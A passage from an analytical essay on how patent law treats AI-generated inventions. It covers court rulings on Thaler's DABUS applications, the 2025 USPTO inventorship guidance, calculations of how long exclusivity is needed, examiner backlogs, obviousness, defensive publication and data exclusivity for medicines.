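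An AI-made invention can therefore get a German patent if the applicant names a human who contributed to it. The applicant must name the inventor truthfully, to the best of his knowledge, but the office does not normally check. A person who believes she is the real inventor can demand the application for herself, but DABUS can't, so a generous view of its owner's contribution may go unchallenged. The ruling did not give Thaler a patent, because the office still had to examine whether his container was new and inventive.

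Switzerland has gone further in defining the contribution. In *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court announced that a person qualifies as an inventor if she contributes substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognises the result as a patentable invention and applies for a patent. Thaler met this test, and the court ordered the Swiss office to resume examining the application with him as the inventor.

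Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) regarded AI-made inventions as a matter of legislative policy, and SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal in March 2026. The exception is South Africa, where Thaler obtained a patent in July 2021 for an invention without a traditional human inventor, according to ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*. South Africa's office did not examine whether inventions were new or inventive, so the grant only weakly supports his position.

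### The American guidance

On 28 November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on AI. The old guidance used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person who worked with an AI system had contributed enough. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) drops that test for someone who works alone with AI, because a machine can't be a joint inventor. It classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary American rule that a human must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working solution. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

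Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns one that works. A German court might accept her as the inventor because she started the search and picked the result. An American court would have to decide whether she conceived the molecule when she read the answer or had only a goal until the system supplied the solution. The guidance allows AI to "generate ideas" for a human inventor but does not specify how much of the idea must come from that person.

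Her application would probably pass the American patent office, which presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. The patent would be at greater risk if she later sued a competitor, who could question her under oath about how she found the molecule. If no human conceived it, correcting the list of inventors can't save the patent. It would help her to keep records of her own reasoning, although such records can also show how little of the work was hers, as the Munich claimant discovered.

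Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the new guidance to a change of administration, not a change in the law. They compare it to a sports league telling referees to enforce an existing rule differently, here more in favour of applicants. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) still presented it as the current approach in March 2026, in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*. The USPTO also refuses to let applicants rely on the filing date of a foreign application that names only an AI tool as inventor, so naming the machine abroad can leave them with a later priority date in the United States.

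### Why patents are more generous to AI users than copyright

The maker of the laptop logo in Munich did not gain copyright by making an open-ended request. If he had instead asked for a container and received one that was new and inventive, he might have been its inventor under German law because he started the search and recognised the result.

The difference comes from what each right protects. A judge in a copyright case looks for the author's choices in the finished work. A patent examiner asks whether an invention is new and non-obvious compared with what the public already knew, which doesn't depend on who or what thought of it. The inventor's name matters mainly because the law has to give the right to somebody.

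Patent law is stricter in other ways. An applicant must pay fees and wait for an examination, and a patent expires much sooner than copyright. But a patent also binds people who later arrive at the same invention independently, and AI makes this more likely because two engineers can put the same problem to the same model. A wrongly granted patent can therefore do more harm than wrongly recognised copyright in a picture.

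Copyright and patent law both reward applicants who play down the machine's part. This is harder to justify in patent law, because legislators could let the owner or user of a machine claim its inventions openly, and applicants could then describe the machine's part truthfully without losing the patent.

Legislators have not decided that AI-made inventions need a patent incentive. Applicants in Germany can patent them because the threshold for naming a human inventor is low. In *End of the line*, Maling (2023) asks whether the law should reward firms merely for amassing computing power. The answer depends partly on how much exclusivity an invention needs to pay for itself.

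### How long an invention needs protection

William Nordhaus's *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969) analyses how long patents should last. A longer patent gives firms a reason to spend more on research, but it also makes the public wait longer for competitive prices. The best length balances the extra invention against the longer wait.

The break-even part of this trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose an invention costs F to develop and earns a profit of π a year until the exclusivity ends, then nothing. At an interest rate r, T years of exclusivity are worth

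π × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

on the day sales begin. Setting this equal to F gives the number of years the inventor needs:

T = −ln(1 − rF/π) / r.

At a profit of €1 million a year and interest of 5%, an inventor needs about 10.2 years to recover a cost of €8 million. If AI cuts that cost by 90%, to €0.8 million, she needs about ten months. The recovery time falls by more than 90% because interest builds up over a much shorter period.

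The table compares the two inventions under a patent that runs for the full 20 years from the first sale. It assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that each unit costs the same to make. Then people who would have bought at a competitive price but not at the patent holder's price lose an amount equal to half her profit. All amounts are values on the first day of sales.

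| | Costly invention | Cheap invention |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | €8 million | €0.8 million |
| Exclusivity needed to break even | 10.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Inventor's gain from 20 years, after costs | €4.6 million | €11.8 million |
| Loss to those who go without after break-even | €2.3 million | €5.9 million |

A uniform term therefore gives the largest surplus to the inventor who spent least. Legislators can't shorten it for cheap inventions, because World Trade Organization members have agreed to offer at least 20 years from filing. Higher annual renewal fees would lead owners to give up patents that earn little, but the cheap invention in the table earns as much as the costly one.

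#### What the formula leaves out

The calculation counts only the cost of the successful project. If only one project in ten succeeds and each costs €0.8 million, the revenue from the success has to cover €8 million of research, and the inventor again needs 10.2 years of exclusivity. The seller of generated pictures had the same difficulty, with one success in 20. AI shortens the exclusivity the inventor needs only if it also makes failures cheap or helps her avoid them.

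A patent's 20-year term runs from the application, not the first sale, so an inventor who then needs eight years to bring a product to market has at most 12 years of protection left.

The formula also leaves out any profit she could make without a patent. If rivals need ten months to copy the cheap invention, she recovers her costs during that head start and doesn't need a patent. But AI can shorten the head start, as it did for software. If a rival arrived after two months, she would earn back only about €166,000 of the €800,000 she spent.

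The public benefit of an invention also depends on how soon someone else would have made it. If three firms put the same question to similar AI systems and one applies for a patent a month before the others, that firm can get up to 20 years of exclusivity for a month's progress. Later inventors who want to improve the product have to pay for a licence or wait. Both points weaken the case for patents on inventions that many people could now make cheaply.

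### More applications than examiners can handle

AI can draft a patent application in hours, but an examiner still has to read it, search the prior art and answer the applicant's arguments. If an office receives and decides 100,000 applications a year, and AI raises filings by 20% while examiners work no faster, the backlog grows by 20,000 a year. After five years, applicants wait about a year longer. Hurried examiners may also grant patents that courts later revoke, and in the meantime competitors may pay for licences they don't need.

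The US patent office is under pressure, but the published figures do not show that AI caused it. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the US government's auditors, puts the backlog of unexamined applications at 838,000 in January 2025 and 756,000 in August 2026. The backlog fell by about 10% while the office was making examiners review more applications, cutting their training and giving them more AI search tools. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%.

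The office wants fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications, but the auditors think it is unlikely to reach that target before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and people the auditors interviewed warned that the heavier workload could keep it high and lower the quality of examination. The office would therefore have little capacity to absorb a surge of AI-written applications.

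Brachmann (2026), in *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling*, reports that newly published inventions in generative AI increased more in 2024 and 2025 combined than in the preceding decade. These figures count patents and applications on AI technology, so they indicate how many firms are working on it, not how many inventions, such as containers or molecules, AI has produced.

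Patent offices can use AI as well. According to *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026), Barry Schindler, the American office's acting commissioner for patents, says that AI agents could help shorten the review process to one year. In the example above, the backlog would stay level if examiners used AI to decide 20% more applications. It is unclear whether they could do so without granting worse patents, and the one-year target is only a forecast.

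Fees also provide some protection against stockpiling. Generating the earlier stockpile of 300,000 pictures cost €15,000. If drafting and filing a patent application costs €5,000, 300,000 applications would cost €1.5 billion. AI can lower the drafting costs but not the official fees, which legislators could raise for anyone who files in bulk.

### When the skilled person has AI

Cheap invention may also make patents harder to get. An invention is unpatentable if it was obvious to the skilled person, and courts assume that person has the ordinary tools of the field. Once every packaging engineer has an AI system that tries thousands of container shapes overnight, a shape it readily finds is hardly inventive.

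Ryan Abbott, a legal scholar and one of Thaler's lawyers, developed this argument in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). He proposed that once inventive machines become the standard means of research in a field, judges should assess obviousness by what such a machine can do. The test could be whether standard machines can easily reproduce the invention. As the machines improve, fewer inventions would qualify for patents, until everything would be obvious and little would be left to patent.

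Some fields are close to meeting the condition for Abbott's argument. AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, so a judge could reasonably assume that the skilled programmer uses it. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. However, tools that are routine at a leading AI laboratory may be unknown in a small packaging firm.

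The law has not adapted to this change. Germany's Federal Court of Justice left open whether and when the use of AI rules out an inventive step. It did say that the test is whether the prior art suggested the invention, and that the inventor's own reasoning is not decisive. This helps inventors who use AI, because the machine's involvement does not disqualify them. It could later hurt those who don't, since hard work would not make an invention patentable if the prior art and an ordinary AI tool made it obvious. The American guidance of November 2025 addresses inventorship and does not change the test for obviousness.

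Abbott's test would be difficult to apply. A judge in 2032 might have to decide whether a container was obvious in 2026. She could give the prior art to an AI system and see whether it proposes the container, but a system trained after 2026 may have learned from the patent. An older system would avoid that problem, but its answers would vary between runs. If the container appeared in three runs out of 100, the judge would need a rule for how many are enough.

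A stricter inventive-step standard would be welcome for inventions that cost little and need no testing, because the public would probably get them without a patent. It would be a problem for a molecule that any chemist's AI would suggest but that costs €80 million to test on patients, because inventive step depends on how hard the idea was to find, not on the cost of proving that it works.

### Machine-made publications that block patents

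An inventor can't patent what others have already published, even if she never saw it. Firms have therefore long published their own minor inventions so that nobody can patent them. People can do the same with AI-generated descriptions of possible inventions, and the artist Alexander Reben launched a website for this purpose, All Prior Art, in 2016. Current AI systems can write millions of descriptions that are far more plausible than those from Reben's early software.

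Thaler's machine-invented container shows how such a publication can block a patent. As the High Court recounts, the British office treated his first international application as withdrawn before he filed a second, related one, so he lost the earlier filing date. The first application had already been published, and as prior art it would very probably have defeated the second for lack of novelty. The same publication would count against anyone else who applied to patent the container today.

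This is one application, and a patent office published it, not a website full of generated text. The American evidence from 2026 is GAO's description of AI search tools. These tools should make obscure publications easier to find, so a generated description that would once have gone unnoticed may now stop a patent. Neither source shows how often that happens.

A vague publication does little to block later patents, because it normally destroys an invention's novelty only if it tells the skilled person enough to make the invention work. A machine that outputs the phrase "a container with a curved wall" has not disclosed Thaler's design, and a list of a million molecules may not tell a chemist how to produce them. European law also allows a patent on a known substance for a new medical use. But the disclosure requirement will protect later patents less as AI gets better at working out the details,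 and a skilled person using AI would need less instruction to make a published idea work. Even a publication that leaves out too much to destroy novelty may make a later invention obvious.

Blocking a patent on the cheap container benefits the public, but blocking one on a promising molecule may do harm, because a drug company may refuse to pay for trials if anyone can sell the resulting drug. Someone who publishes a molecule to keep medicines free could therefore prevent a drug from reaching the market.

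### Trials, factories and frontier research

AI lowers some of the costs of invention much less than the cost of having the idea. Suppose a medicine costs €20 million to discover and €80 million to test, and earns €10 million a year. With interest at 5% and all costs counted on the day sales begin, it needs 13.9 years of exclusivity to recover its costs. If AI cuts the discovery cost by 90%, the total falls only from €100 million to €82 million, and the medicine still needs 10.6 years. AI may also help companies choose better candidates and run trials more efficiently, but they still have to give the medicine to patients and wait for the results.

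If an inventor builds a factory for €50 million, a rival who wants to make the same product needs one too, so the cost of the factory gives the rival no price advantage. But the rival can skip the cost of learning which design works, including the cost of failed prototypes. The incentive argument is therefore strongest where the expensive work produces information, as a clinical trial does, and weaker where it produces a machine or a building.

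Research with AI also costs money. OpenAI puts its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. That comes to $528,000 over 220 working days, or about $5.3 million a year for a team of ten, excluding salaries. List prices are what an outside customer would pay and may well exceed OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI is also one of the world's leading AI laboratories, so its use is probably far from typical. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that all research with AI is as cheap as generating a five-cent picture. The relevant cost is that of the whole search, which may be expensive even when producing the final answer is cheap.

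### Rewards for testing

Legislators can give companies an incentive to run clinical trials without granting a patent on the idea. Medicines regulators require evidence that a new product is safe and effective. A company that sells a generic, a copy of an existing medicine, normally relies on the original company's trials instead of repeating them. Data exclusivity prevents it from relying on those trials for a fixed period.

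Under the EU's Directive 2001/83 on medicines, as amended in 2004, a generic company has to wait eight years after the original medicine's authorisation before it can rely on the original's trials in an application, and ten years before it can sell its copy. A new use with significant benefits can add another year. In 2023 the Commission proposed changing these periods. The United States gives five years of protection for medicines with a new active ingredient and 12 for biological medicines, which are made by living cells.

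Data exclusivity does not depend on who or what invented the medicine. A company that runs the trials and wins approval gets its period of exclusivity even if an AI system suggested the molecule, its structure was obvious, or a website published it years before. Data exclusivity is therefore a better way than a looser patent rule to protect molecules that are cheap to find but expensive to test.

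In the example, ten years of exclusivity would bring in about €79 million, slightly less than the €82 million the medicine cost. Another six or seven months would cover the difference. Data exclusivity allows rivals to run their own trials, but the example assumes that none does. For a very profitable medicine a rival might, although repeating trials wastes money and exposes patients to tests whose results are already known. A patent would stop that rival from selling the medicine, so companies will want one where they can get it.

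A fixed period has the same defect as the 20-year patent, because it gives the same number of years to a €10 million trial and an €800 million one. Legislators could link the period to what the company spent, but the company would have a reason to overstate its spending, and officials would have to decide which expenses were necessary. They could also let competitors enter the market earlier if they share the cost of the trial. Under EU chemicals law, which works roughly this way, a firm that registers a substance can use animal tests that an earlier registrant paid for, but must contribute to their cost. If a generic company paid half of the €80 million, the original company would get €40 million back sooner and lose some of its sales, while patients would get a cheaper medicine years earlier.
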